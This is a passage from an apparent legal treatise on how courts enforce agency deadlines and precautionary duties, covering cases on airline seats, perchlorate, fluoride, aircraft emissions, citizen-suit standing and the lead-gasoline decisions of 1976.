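A deadline can force an agency to decide without dictating the decision. After OSHA issued an emergency standard in June 2021 to protect health workers from COVID-19, its statute required it to begin a permanent rulemaking and provided that it "shall promulgate a standard" within six months. OSHA meanwhile put much of its effort into a vaccination rule for large employers, which the Supreme Court blocked, and it missed the deadline. Nurses' unions asked a court to order OSHA to issue a permanent standard within 30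 days.

In the D.C. Circuit's *In re National Nurses United* (2022), Judge Rao refused to order OSHA to issue a standard. The statute that set the deadline also allows OSHA to end any rulemaking by determining that no rule should issue, so OSHA had to go through the process but did not have to produce a standard, even though it still considered the danger grave. Rao noted that the unions had not asked the court to make OSHA finish the process, which it had ordered in other cases.

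In the dispute over airline seats, uncertainty about safety defeated the deadline altogether. A passenger group called Flyers Rights had petitioned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2015 to regulate seat size, and the agency had twice refused. In October 2018 Congress provided that within a year the FAA "shall issue regulations" that set minimum dimensions for passenger seats and "that are necessary for the safety of passengers". The FAA missed the deadline, and more than two years later it had not begun a rulemaking, according to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented Flyers Rights.

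The D.C. Circuit's decision in *In re Flyers Rights Education Fund* (2023) depended largely on the word "and". Judge Walker read the provision as describing regulations that both set minimum seat dimensions and are necessary for safety. At oral argument, Judge Tatel had asked whether someone told to buy a car that is "fast and red" could ignore the color. Under Walker's reading, this law gave the FAA neither the duty nor the power to set minimum dimensions unless they were necessary for safety. Flyers Rights therefore had to show that the rules were necessary and, because it was seeking mandamus, to show this clearly and indisputably.

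The group argued that cramped seats slow evacuations and cause blood clots. The FAA had run evacuation tests and reviewed nearly 300 real evacuations, and it reported that seat size made little or no difference to how long they took. In its view, standing up takes less time than opening the exits and clearing the aisle. Evidence from 2017 suggested that blood clots on flights are rare and that seat size doesn't cause them. Walker accepted that many seats are uncomfortably small, but concluded that nobody had shown beyond dispute that they were dangerous.

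Walker's reading of the grammar is reasonable, though he acknowledged that it may not be the only one. Congress may have meant that some minimum was necessary, and used the word "necessary" to tell the FAA how large to make it. It is odd for a legislature to order a rule within twelve months if it thinks the rule may be unauthorized. Walker's reading also gives the one-year deadline little effect, since the FAA could let it pass without formally deciding anything.

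The standard of proof hurt the passengers most in the seat case. Residual uncertainty had not excused the agency in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but here the passengers had to establish the disputed fact before the FAA had any duty, so ordinary doubt was enough for the agency to win. Congress could have avoided this by ordering the FAA to decide by October 2019 whether minimum seat dimensions were necessary. A court could have enforced that deadline regardless of the evidence on evacuations.

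Flyers Rights filed a new petition in October 2022, asking for nine specific dimensions that would fit at least 90 percent of the public. The FAA denied it in April 2023, and FlyersRights (2023) announced in July that it had asked the agency to reconsider.

### Perchlorate and the decision that EPA could not take back

Two months after the seat decision, the same court reached the opposite result on perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel and fireworks that gets into drinking water. Perchlorate can keep the thyroid from absorbing iodide, which can harm the developing brains of fetuses and infants. The Safe Drinking Water Act gives the EPA considerable freedom to choose which contaminants to regulate. But once the agency determines that a contaminant meets the statutory test, it "shall" propose a rule within 24 months and issue a final one within 18 months of the proposal, with a possible nine-month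 extension.

The EPA made that determination for perchlorate in February 2011 and then missed the deadline for a proposal. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued in 2016, and the EPA agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The agency had meanwhile built a new model of perchlorate's effects at the urging of its Science Advisory Board. The new model raised the range of levels of concern from the 1 to 47 micrograms per liter considered in 2011 to 18 to 90. The EPA also had newer data showing less perchlorate in the water. In July 2020 it announced that perchlorate no longer met the test and withdrew the determination.

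In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Regan* (2023), Judge Sentelle held that the EPA could not withdraw its decision to regulate a contaminant under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Act let the agency choose whether to regulate, but once it chose to, it had to set a limit. The EPA argued that regulating a contaminant that no longer seemed to need it would mean ignoring its duty to use the best available science. Sentelle answered that the agency should use new science to decide the level of the limit, and could not use it to reconsider whether to have one.

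Judge Pan agreed that the withdrawal was unlawful but disagreed with this reasoning. She wrote that nothing in the Act forbids the EPA to withdraw a determination, and that Congress knew how to stop the agency from backtracking, since another provision requires any revision of a final drinking-water rule to protect health at least as well as the original. If the best evidence no longer supports any rule, Sentelle's reading forces water systems to pay to test for something the EPA doesn't think worth regulating. Pan would instead have ruled against the EPA because it relied on a perchlorate level associated with a one-point drop in average IQ in the most sensitive group, and because it updated its data selectively. The new figures came from California and Massachusetts, which had adopted their own limits, and California accounted for 320 of the 540 samples in which the original survey found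 perchlorate.

Pan's argument is appealing as policy, and she is right that the Act does not mention withdrawal. But her rule would let an agency withdraw its finding whenever new studies appeared, which would give it good reason to miss the deadline and wait for some. Pan herself observed that the science is unlikely to change much in 24 months, so the issue arose only because the EPA was years late.

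The FAA had no enforceable duty to issue seat rules because it was uncertain whether they were necessary for safety, and no one had authoritatively decided that they were. The EPA did have a duty to regulate perchlorate because it had decided in 2011 that perchlorate met the test for regulation, and its later doubts came too late to undo that duty.

The EPA published a new proposal on January 6, 2026. Its fact sheet (EPA, 2026) gives a health goal of 20 micrograms per liter and three possible enforceable limits of 20, 40 and 80. In the proposal, the EPA (2026) says it is compelled to act because it reads the 2023 decision as requiring a rule even where a contaminant no longer meets the statutory test. *Under Order, EPA Says It Will Propose Drinking Water Limit For Perchlorate* (Phillis, 2026) quotes the agency's complaint that most of the roughly 66,000 water systems affected would bear substantial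 costs with "limited or no corresponding public health benefits". Pan predicted a very similar result.

The agency still has considerable discretion over what the rule will require. A limit of 80 would be four times the health goal, although the Act normally requires a limit as close to the goal as is feasible and allows alternatives only in limited circumstances. Some would prefer no rule at all, including the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government (*Advocacy Calls on EPA to Withdraw Proposed Perchlorate Standards*, 2026). The final rule is due in May 2027, more than 16 years after the determination.

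### New dates for old ones

A court that finds an agency unlawfully late usually sets a new deadline, which can be very short. In 1983, after a three-year delay, the D.C. Circuit gave OSHA 30 days to propose a rule on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. Courts sometimes supervise the agency instead. The same court required the Mine Safety and Health Administration to file regular reports on its progress toward a rule. Often the two sides negotiate a schedule and put it in a consent decree, as they did for perchlorate.

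These orders force the agency to answer, but the answer may disappoint the people who sued. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit found that the EPA had taken too long to respond to a petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos, and the EPA eventually complied by denying the petition. The EPA issued a lead-dust rule in 2019 in response to Schroeder's order, and the groups had to sue again. In May 2021, nearly twelve years after the groups' petition, the Ninth Circuit sent that rule back to the agency by two votes to one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *A Community Voice v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021). The court concluded that the standards still did not identify all the levels of lead that harm health, according to Justia's *A Community Voice v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2021).

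An agency may argue that meeting a deadline is impossible. Judges are stricter about this than Sunstein and Vermeule would be, at least in the Tenth Circuit, where the court ordered the Secretary to act despite a spending freeze imposed by Congress. In practice, an agency is more likely to get more time than to be excused from the duty. Schroeder allowed the EPA to change her lead-paint schedule only if new information showed that it had to. After the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, the EPA and the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed to move the perchlorate proposal from November 21 to January 2 but kept the date for the final rule, as reported in NGWA's *Perchlorate SDWA proposal deadline is postponed to January 2026* (2025).

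An agency will have a harder time arguing that unsettled science makes a deadline impossible to meet, because it can nearly always issue some decision on the evidence it has. The EPA did avoid having to set a new acid rain standard because the science was unsettled, but the five-year deadline in that case applied to reviewing the old standards, which the agency had done.

### How often agencies meet their deadlines

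Several studies cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies miss statutory deadlines much more often than they meet them. In the cases above, the EPA's original lead-dust rule was due in April 1994 and came out in January 2001, and its first perchlorate proposal was more than six years late. Because nobody sues over a deadline that an agency has met, these cases aren't representative.

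*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, found that only about 8 percent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. The EPA had the most, with more than 600 between 1987 and 2003. In a 2016 study, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted statutes instead and found rulemaking deadlines in about 7 percent of their sample.

Deadlines seem to speed agencies up only modestly. Other things being equal, an agency with a deadline finishes a few months sooner on average than one without. This is a correlation, and Congress does not set deadlines at random. The true effect is smaller if Congress tends to set them for matters that agencies would have hurried anyway, and larger if it tends to set them for matters that agencies have been avoiding.

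Agencies miss some statutory deadlines because the deadlines are tight. An average rulemaking takes between one and two years, and many deadlines fall between 12 and 24 months, so an agency working at its normal pace would miss a fair number of them.

### Whether deadlines do more harm than good

Critics argue that deadlines distort an agency's priorities, because the agency will put a problem with an enforceable deadline ahead of other urgent problems, even if those are killing more people. Scalia made a similar point about the Bureau of Land Management, whose staff would have had to leave more pressing projects elsewhere if a judge had ordered them to prepare every plan for one part of Utah immediately. The distortion is probably worst where Congress adds a penalty for lateness, such as an automatic ban.

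The usual reply, that Congress is entitled to set priorities through deadlines, is legally correct but assumes that Congress keeps track of what it has asked for. Congress may never compare deadlines that it passed one at a time over several decades. It can at least correct its mistakes by extending a deadline, as it did when it gave the EPA four more years for pesticides, or by paying for more staff.

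Rushing can also lead to worse rules. An agency short of time may consult fewer people, and courts have sometimes let agencies skip public comment when the deadline was very tight and the statute particularly complicated. The agency may also have to act on science that is about to improve. Perchlorate is a strong example for the critics. If the EPA had finished on time, it would have used its older, more alarming estimates. It could not have relaxed the limit when the better model arrived, because the Act forbids weakening a drinking-water rule.

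But the ban on weakening rules caused as much of the trouble there as the deadline did. Under most statutes an agency can revise a rule when the evidence changes, so a mistake made in haste need not be permanent. Waiting also harms the people exposed to the hazard. The EPA spent eight years considering better lead-dust limits while children lived with existing ones that the agency itself did not defend.

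Congress can reduce the risk of haste by setting separate dates for the proposal and the final rule, or by stating a target that courts will weigh but not automatically enforce. It set such a target for immigration applications, which it said the government should process within 180 days. A plaintiff relying on a target must still argue that the delay is unreasonable, and the target clearly helps on only one of the six *TRAC* factors.

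## Citizen suits and who may bring them

An agency that misses a deadline or neglects a duty may face no consequences unless somebody sues. Congress has encouraged people to sue since 1970, when it put a citizen-suit provision into the Clean Air Act, and it later added such provisions to most other major environmental statutes. They let private persons sue to enforce the law, including against an agency that fails to perform a duty.

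Citizen-suit provisions usually let "any person" sue, but a plaintiff must still have standing and identify a duty that leaves the agency no choice. Both requirements are harder to meet when the danger is uncertain.

### How a suit under section 304 works

Section 304 of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, allows suits against polluters and against the head of the EPA. A suit against the EPA goes roughly as follows:

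1. The plaintiff identifies a nondiscretionary duty that the EPA has failed to perform.
2. The plaintiff sends the EPA a notice that names the legal provision and describes the failure with reasonable specificity.
3. The plaintiff waits 60 days, or 180 days if the complaint is that the EPA has delayed unreasonably. This gives the agency a chance to comply without a lawsuit.
4. The plaintiff files in a federal district court, which is a trial court. The judge decides whether the duty exists and whether the EPA has failed to perform it.
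5. If the plaintiff wins, the judge orders the EPA to perform the duty. The judge can't fine the agency but can make it pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

A claim can be dismissed if the plaintiff's notice omits it. Under a similar provision of the Endangered Species Act, a group called Conservation Force gave notice that the Interior Department had missed the deadline for a 90-day finding, then sued over both that finding and a later 12-month finding. The judge dismissed the second claim because the notice had not mentioned the 12-month finding.

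Citizen suits work best when the agency's duty has a deadline. In July 2026 a federal judge in California gave the EPA until February 6, 2027, to identify the areas that violate its 2024 limit on soot, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). Silva (2026), in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*, also reports an early 2027 deadline. A month before the order, the D.C. Circuit had rejected the EPA's request to strike down the limit.

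A petition for review, unlike a citizen suit, challenges something the agency has done, such as issuing a rule or refusing a request for one. Under section 307 of the Clean Air Act, it goes straight to a court of appeals, which examines the agency's reasons. *Massachusetts v. EPA* was such a case. A citizen suit challenges an agency's failure to act, so there may be no reasons to examine, and the judge decides only whether the agency had to act.

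### Whether a suit can force an endangerment judgment

*Massachusetts* left open whether the EPA ever has to decide if a pollutant is dangerous. Two judges on the same trial court in Washington later gave opposite answers in cases about aircraft.

Section 231 of the Clean Air Act is worded almost exactly like the section on cars. The EPA Administrator "shall, from time to time" propose standards for any pollutant from aircraft engines that "in his judgment" contributes to dangerous air pollution. Standards are plainly mandatory once the Administrator has made that judgment, but the dispute was about whether he has to make it.

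Environmental groups petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from ships, aircraft and other nonroad vehicles, and sued after it had neither granted nor denied their petitions for more than two years. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2011), Judge Henry Kennedy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the EPA had to judge whether aircraft emissions endanger public health or welfare, but did not have to make that judgment for the other sources.

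The section on ships and nonroad vehicles provides that "if" the Administrator finds a danger, he "may" regulate. Kennedy saw no duty to make that finding, because neighboring paragraphs gave the EPA dates for making findings and this one did not, and because ordering a finding would achieve little if the EPA could then decline to regulate. The aircraft section uses "shall" throughout. Kennedy reasoned that "shall" would mean very little if the EPA could avoid its duty to regulate by never asking whether aircraft pollution is dangerous. He accepted that Congress might sometimes pair an optional first step with a mandatory second one, but saw no sign of that where the first step was a factual question.

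Despite that victory, another judge ruled in March 2012 that the EPA had not yet delayed unreasonably. The agency proposed a finding in 2015 and completed it in 2016, after the groups had sued again.

The second case concerned leaded fuel, which many small piston-engine planes still burn. Friends of the Earth petitioned the EPA in October 2006, got no answer, and sued in March 2012. On July 19 the EPA denied the petition, explaining that it needed more data and expected to decide by mid- to late 2015. The next day it asked the judge to rule in its favor.

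In *Friends of the Earth v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that making the endangerment judgment was not a duty she could enforce. She wrote that the word "shall" in the aircraft section applies to issuing standards, and that no similar command applies to making the judgment. She also relied on *Sierra Club v. Thomas* (1987), in which the D.C. Circuit reserved citizen suits for clear-cut failures and warned judges against inferring deadlines from a statute's general design. To grant the request, she would have had to set a schedule for all the research and analysis leading up to the judgment.

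Jackson also pointed out that Friends of the Earth now had a refusal it could challenge in the D.C. Circuit, which suggests one way to reconcile the two rulings. The EPA had not answered the petition in 2011 but had by 2013. Once an agency has answered, it has to defend its reasons in a court of appeals, so a trial judge has less need to find an implied duty.

But this does not remove the conflict. Kennedy's plaintiffs had a separate claim for an answer to their petitions, and he told them to rely on it for ships and nonroad vehicles. He could have done the same for aircraft. The judges read the same sentence differently, and neither ruling binds other judges.

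Jackson's reading is closer to the grammar, while Kennedy's makes better sense of why Congress wrote "shall". Her use of the 1987 decision is less convincing than it looks. That decision also held that complaints of unreasonable delay with no fixed deadline belonged in the court of appeals, but in 1990 Congress amended section 304 to let trial judges hear them. (The amendment still requires a nondiscretionary duty, so it doesn't settle the argument.)

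The safest course for a plaintiff is therefore to petition, sue for an answer if none comes, and challenge the answer if it is a refusal. This can take many years. In April 2014, Friends of the Earth asked the EPA to reconsider its refusal (Earthjustice, *Petition for Reconsideration*, 2014). The EPA did not find that lead from these planes endangers public health until October 2023, 17 years after the first petition.

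### Fluoride and a judge who weighed the science

The Toxic Substances Control Act gives petitioners much more power. Under section 21, anyone may ask the EPA to regulate a chemical, and the agency has 90 days to answer. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. The judge then decides the matter "de novo", meaning afresh and with no deference to the EPA. If the petitioner shows that the chemical more likely than not presents an "unreasonable risk", the judge must order the EPA to begin the process of regulating it.

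The judge may also let the EPA postpone the work if the agency lacks resources and is already dealing with greater risks. So if the EPA cites scientific doubt or a backlog under section 21, it has to prove its case at trial.

In November 2016, Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and others petitioned the EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water, arguing that it harms the developing brain. American water systems add fluoride to prevent tooth decay, at a recommended level of 0.7 milligrams per liter, and about 200 million people drink fluoridated water. The EPA denied the petition in February 2017, and the petitioners sued.

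Judge Edward Chen held a trial in June 2020 with competing experts. He then paused the case to wait for a review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. After a second trial in early 2024, he ruled for the petitioners on September 24.

Chen followed the steps of an ordinary EPA risk assessment:

- **Hazard.** The National Toxicology Program had reviewed 72 studies in humans. It concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per liter is associated with lower IQ in children, but found too little data to judge 0.7. For the sake of argument, Chen used a hazard level of 4 milligrams per liter, a figure generous to the EPA.
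- **Exposure.** He compared this with the 0.7 milligrams per liter in fluoridated water.
- **Safety margin.** The EPA normally wants exposure to be at least ten times lower than the hazard level, because some people are more sensitive than others. Dividing 4 by 10 gives a safe level of 0.4, and 0.7 is above it.

Chen thought the margin should be 100. The figure of 4 was the lowest level at which harm had clearly appeared, not a level at which researchers had found none, and the EPA usually adds a second factor of ten in such cases. The safe level would then be 0.04.

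A second calculation used fluoride levels in the urine of pregnant women. An analysis that pooled studies from several countries associated 0.28 milligrams per liter with a loss of one IQ point in the child. The American median was 0.8, and the level among more heavily exposed women was 1.89, so many women were already above the hazard level. ADA News' *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride* quotes Chen's conclusion that the population was at risk of losing "over four IQ points". However, the 0.28 is a deliberately cautious estimate, and the true figure is probably higher.

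Chen wrote that he was not finding with certainty that fluoridated water harms people. The EPA had argued that the effect of low doses was unclear, but he considered this a reason for a wide safety margin, since a margin exists to cover doubt about where harm begins. The EPA had used similar doubts in *Massachusetts* as a reason to wait, but here they counted in favor of regulating.

This is standard toxicology, but a large enough margin can make a substance an "unreasonable risk" without good evidence that anyone is harmed at the levels people encounter. The American Dental Association and 12 other groups urged the EPA to appeal. Law360's *Fluoride Ruling Charts Path To Bypass EPA Risk Evaluations* (2024) describes the ruling as a way around the agency's own risk evaluations, which ordinarily come before a rule. Still, Congress chose to let a judge decide, and Judge Chen had heard weeks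 of expert testimony. He also left the remedy to the EPA, which could have chosen something milder than a ban, such as a warning label.

### The fluoride appeal

The EPA appealed and continued the appeal under the second Trump administration. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the agency raised legal objections and did not ask the appeals court to review Chen's scientific findings.

In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out Judge Chen's decision on May 21, 2026, holding that he had taken over the case from the parties. Both sides had agreed to leave the National Toxicology Program's review out of the first trial, and both later asked him to rule on the evidence from that trial. Chen instead paused the case for a year and a half and insisted on seeing the review. The panel called this "well beyond the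 pale" and told him to decide again using only the first trial's record.

The EPA had also argued that the trial judge should have considered only the evidence in the 2016 petition. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because both sides had brought new evidence to the first trial, but it left open what the rule should be in other cases.

The appeals court did not decide whether fluoridated water is dangerous. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* calls the ruling "important, but narrow". The decision is unpublished, so it is not precedent. But the EPA is no longer under an order to regulate fluoride, and Chen has to judge the science as it stood in 2020. He may well find that difficult, since he had said repeatedly that he needed newer evidence.

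The judges were right that a court should generally let the parties choose their evidence. But the result is awkward, because a judge must now decide under the statute whether a chemical presents a risk while ignoring six years of research on it. The petitioners can file a new petition that cites the newer studies, but they would be starting again ten years after the first one.

The ruling may also cost the plaintiffs their legal fees, since they no longer have a win. They had asked for $9.5 million in December 2025, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Meanwhile, the EPA has begun its own review of fluoride under the Safe Drinking Water Act, which Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* describes as a priority of EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin.

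### Standing and the Massachusetts coastline

Even when an agency has a clear duty and the statute broadly allows citizen suits, a plaintiff needs standing. The Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes, and the Supreme Court has read this as requiring a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court can remedy.

Congress can't waive the requirement that a plaintiff show an actual or imminent injury. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a wildlife group used the Endangered Species Act, which lets "any person" sue, to challenge a rule that exempted American projects abroad from a duty to consult about endangered animals. Two members had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the animals' habitats and said they hoped to return. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, held that hoping to return "some day" was not an imminent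 injury, and that Congress could not give everyone a right to sue merely because the government was breaking the law.

*Lujan* included an exception for cases where Congress has given people a right to a procedure. In those cases, courts relax the requirements that the harm be immediate and that a remedy be certain. For example, someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would stop the dam, even if the dam is years from completion.

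Justice Stevens built on this exception in *Massachusetts*. The Clean Air Act gave the state a right to challenge the EPA's refusal, and he added that a state deserves "special solicitude" in such cases. Massachusetts could not negotiate a climate treaty with China or invade Rhode Island to make it cut emissions. It had given those powers to the federal government when it joined the union, so it needed access to the courts.

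The rest of his reasoning concerned the coast:

- **Injury.** Sea levels had risen 10 to 20 centimeters during the 20th century and had begun to swallow land, much of which the state owned. It expected to lose more by 2100.
- **Cause.** American transport produced about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. That was a meaningful contribution, even if it was a small part of the whole.
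- **Remedy.** Regulating new cars would slow global warming and so reduce the risk.

Stevens wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real".

In his dissent on standing, Chief Justice Roberts found no precedent for relaxing the rules for states. He thought the state had no injury of its own, because global warming affected everyone, and that the evidence of lost land was too weak. The computer model behind the forecast had an average error of about 30 centimeters in measuring the height of the land, and a maximum error of 70, so the error could be as large as the predicted rise in the sea. He wrote that accepting guesses about the year 2100 made the requirement of an imminent injury "utterly toothless".

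Roberts was right about the model, and Stevens had no very good reply to his criticism. But Stevens needed the model less than Roberts suggested, because the EPA had not contested the evidence that the sea was already rising. The land the state had already lost made its case much stronger than a forecast alone would have.

### How standing has tightened since 2007

Later cases have mostly been consistent with Roberts's view. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law allowing the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The challengers often talked to people the government might target, and some had begun flying overseas to speak with them in person.

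Justice Alito, writing for a majority of five, held that a future injury must be "certainly impending". He reasoned that before any harm occurred, the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose to do so under this law, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the communications, and catch one of the plaintiffs in the process. The cost of the flights didn't give the plaintiffs standing, because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. Alito conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and judges have used both phrases since.

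In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously held that doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion lacked standing to challenge the FDA's loosening of its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, but feared having to treat women who suffered complications, against their consciences. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that federal law already protected them from having to take part in abortions, and that the other harms they predicted depended on too many uncertain steps. He also rejected the groups' claim that they were injured by spending money to study and oppose the drug.

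Kavanaugh repeated the point from *Lujan* that a party the government regulates can usually sue without difficulty, as when a car company challenges a strict emissions rule. But someone who complains that the government has failed to regulate a third party, such as a person who breathes car exhaust, has to show how that third party's behavior will cause harm.

States may have lost some of their advantage too. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not challenge federal guidelines on whom to arrest for immigration violations. The majority did not rely on special solicitude, and Justice Gorsuch, writing separately for three justices, advised lower courts to "leave that idea on the shelf". But the Court has not overruled *Massachusetts*, and a state that is losing land still has a better claim to standing than most plaintiffs.

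### Suing over a harm that may never happen

The D.C. Circuit has tried to deal with uncertain harm by asking for numerical estimates of the risk. In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged an EPA rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated that the rule increased each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the rule could be expected to cause skin cancer in two to four of them, and the court accepted that as an injury.

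The approach is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let the Sierra Club argue that, with more than 700,000 members, some were bound to visit the affected forests. Justice Scalia's majority opinion required a named person with a definite injury, but under the cancer calculation nobody can name in advance the two to four people who will fall ill.

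The calculation also requires a reliable estimate of the risk, which may not exist when an agency cites scientific uncertainty. If the agency is right that the evidence is poor, the plaintiff may be unable to show a substantial risk, in which case the judge will dismiss the suit without considering whether the agency's excuse is lawful. Under the exception for procedural rights, a plaintiff needn't prove that the agency would have regulated if it had followed the law, but must still have something concrete at stake.

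People who are already exposed to a suspected hazard are in the best position to sue. A family with lead dust on its window sills can show that it is exposed, even if experts disagree about how much harm the dust does. It is much harder to sue over an unlikely disaster that has never happened and would affect everyone.

Showing exposure may not be enough to establish standing. In its fluoride appeal, the EPA argued that the only plaintiff whose standing counted had water that naturally contains fluoride, according to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling*. Because she would drink some fluoride even if the water company added none, the EPA concluded that the added fluoride had not caused her injury and that no order would cure it. That conclusion is too strong if adding fluoride raises the total she drinks. The Ninth Circuit left the issue to Judge Chen, so after two trials and an appeal,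 the petitioners still do not know whether they had standing to sue.

Suits against polluters face a separate challenge. *Tennessee sewage case could reshape who polices polluters* (Willson, 2026) reports that the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, wants courts to bar outside groups from suing over water pollution, and that observers expect it to take the issue to the Supreme Court. *Top 5 Enviro Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026* (Law360, 2026) mentions another pending case about citizens' power to enforce the Clean Air Act. The usual constitutional objection is that private plaintiffs are doing the President's job of enforcing the law. This objection is weaker when the plaintiff asks a court to make an agency obey a statute.

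### The charge of collusion

Many citizen suits over deadlines end in a settlement. Critics call this "sue and settle." They suspect that officials who want a rule invite a friendly group to sue, then agree to a court-approved deadline that binds the next administration. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted at least 60 lawsuits between 2009 and 2012 in which the EPA chose to settle instead of defending itself.

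The number of settlements is weak evidence of collusion, because an agency that has plainly missed a deadline has almost no defense. Settling saves legal fees and usually gets the agency a more lenient schedule than a judge would set.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides better evidence. In 2014 it examined the 32 major rules that the EPA had issued over about five years and found that nine followed settlements of deadline suits. Each settlement set a schedule for issuing a rule that a statute already required, or for deciding whether a rule was needed, and none specified what the rule would contain. The auditors could not determine officials' motives, but they found little sign that plaintiffs were writing the rules.

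The critics have a stronger argument about priorities. Nine rules out of 32 is a substantial share, and a group that sues over one overdue rule can move it ahead of others that matter more. Companies that will have to pay for the rule often have no say in the schedule. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that a group of power companies lacked standing to contest a settlement over water pollution, because the settlement required the EPA only to conduct a rulemaking and make a decision. The Clean Air Act does require the EPA to publish most proposed settlements of suits against the agency and take comments before they become final.

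In October 2017, EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt issued a directive against what critics call "sue and settle," in which an agency settles a citizen suit by agreeing to a schedule for acting. A later Administrator withdrew the directive in 2022. Only Congress can change the statutory deadlines. Settlements give plaintiffs less control than critics fear. The EPA agreed to a schedule for perchlorate, for instance, but still withdrew its decision to regulate it.

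## Laws that require protection before harm is proved

The passengers who wanted bigger airline seats lost because nobody had shown beyond dispute that small ones were dangerous. Some statutes make that kind of doubt a reason to regulate. They contain a precaution mandate, which requires an agency to protect the public before anyone has proved harm. Other statutes only permit an agency to act early, which is much less useful to someone trying to force a reluctant agency to act.

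### Permission and command

Two decisions from 1976, both about lead, depended on this difference. Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 to raise its octane rating, and by the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American motor gasoline contained it. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, or that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so researchers could not measure the harm from exhaust separately.

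Section 211 of the Clean Air Act provided that the EPA "may" control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA found "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut lead in gasoline in steps over five years.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least a finding that harm was probable. Five of the D.C. Circuit's nine judges disagreed. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Danger depends on severity as well as likelihood, a point the same court later made to Texas in the greenhouse gas case, so no fixed probability could serve as the test. The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and suspected links, though not from "hunches or wild guesses".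 It could also count the lead from cars together with lead from other sources. Otherwise the maker of each source could blame the others, and the agency could never regulate any of them.

Wright wrote that common sense and the statutes "demand regulatory action to prevent harm" even when the regulator is less than certain. But the EPA had already chosen to regulate, and it could have chosen not to, because the statute used the word "may." In October 1973 the D.C. Circuit had ordered the agency to decide within 30 days whether to control lead for health reasons, without telling it what to decide.

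The Natural Resources Defense Council wanted a national limit on lead in the air, whatever its source. Under section 108 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall" list each pollutant that in its Administrator's judgment "has an adverse effect on public health or welfare" and comes from numerous or diverse sources. Listing a pollutant starts a series of deadlines for national standards and state plans. The EPA conceded that lead met both conditions, but argued that a third clause, about pollutants for which the Administrator "plans to issue air quality criteria", let it avoid listing lead by choosing not to have such plans.

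In the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Train* (1976), Judge J. Joseph Smith upheld a trial judge's order that the EPA list lead. The agency's reading of the statute's third clause would have let it avoid the duty imposed by "shall", and every deadline that followed, by not planning to act. Smith read the clause as applying only to the first list, which had been due in early 1971. In a footnote he called it "irrelevant" that gaps in the science might make a standard difficult to set.

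The word "shall" explains most of the difference between the two cases, but the sections also set different thresholds. Section 211 allowed the EPA to act on a danger, while section 108 required it to act only when there was an actual adverse effect, and for that reason Wright called section 108 "not a precautionary statute at all". The agency lost *Train* because it had admitted that lead had such an effect. If it had called the evidence inconclusive, section 108 would have helped the plaintiffs much less.

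A law requires an agency to act before harm is proved only if it both orders the agency to regulate and sets a threshold below proof. Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which covers car emissions, does both. Justice Stevens noted in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that Congress reworded the section in 1977 to endorse the *Ethyl* decision.

### Three kinds of trigger

The condition that obliges an agency to act, its trigger, usually takes one of three forms:

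- Proven harm, as in section 108 in 1970. The agency must act once it finds that something does harm.
- Reasonable anticipation of danger, as in section 202(a)(1).
- Failure to show safety, as in the law on pesticide residues in food. The agency must refuse or withdraw approval unless it can find that the product is safe.

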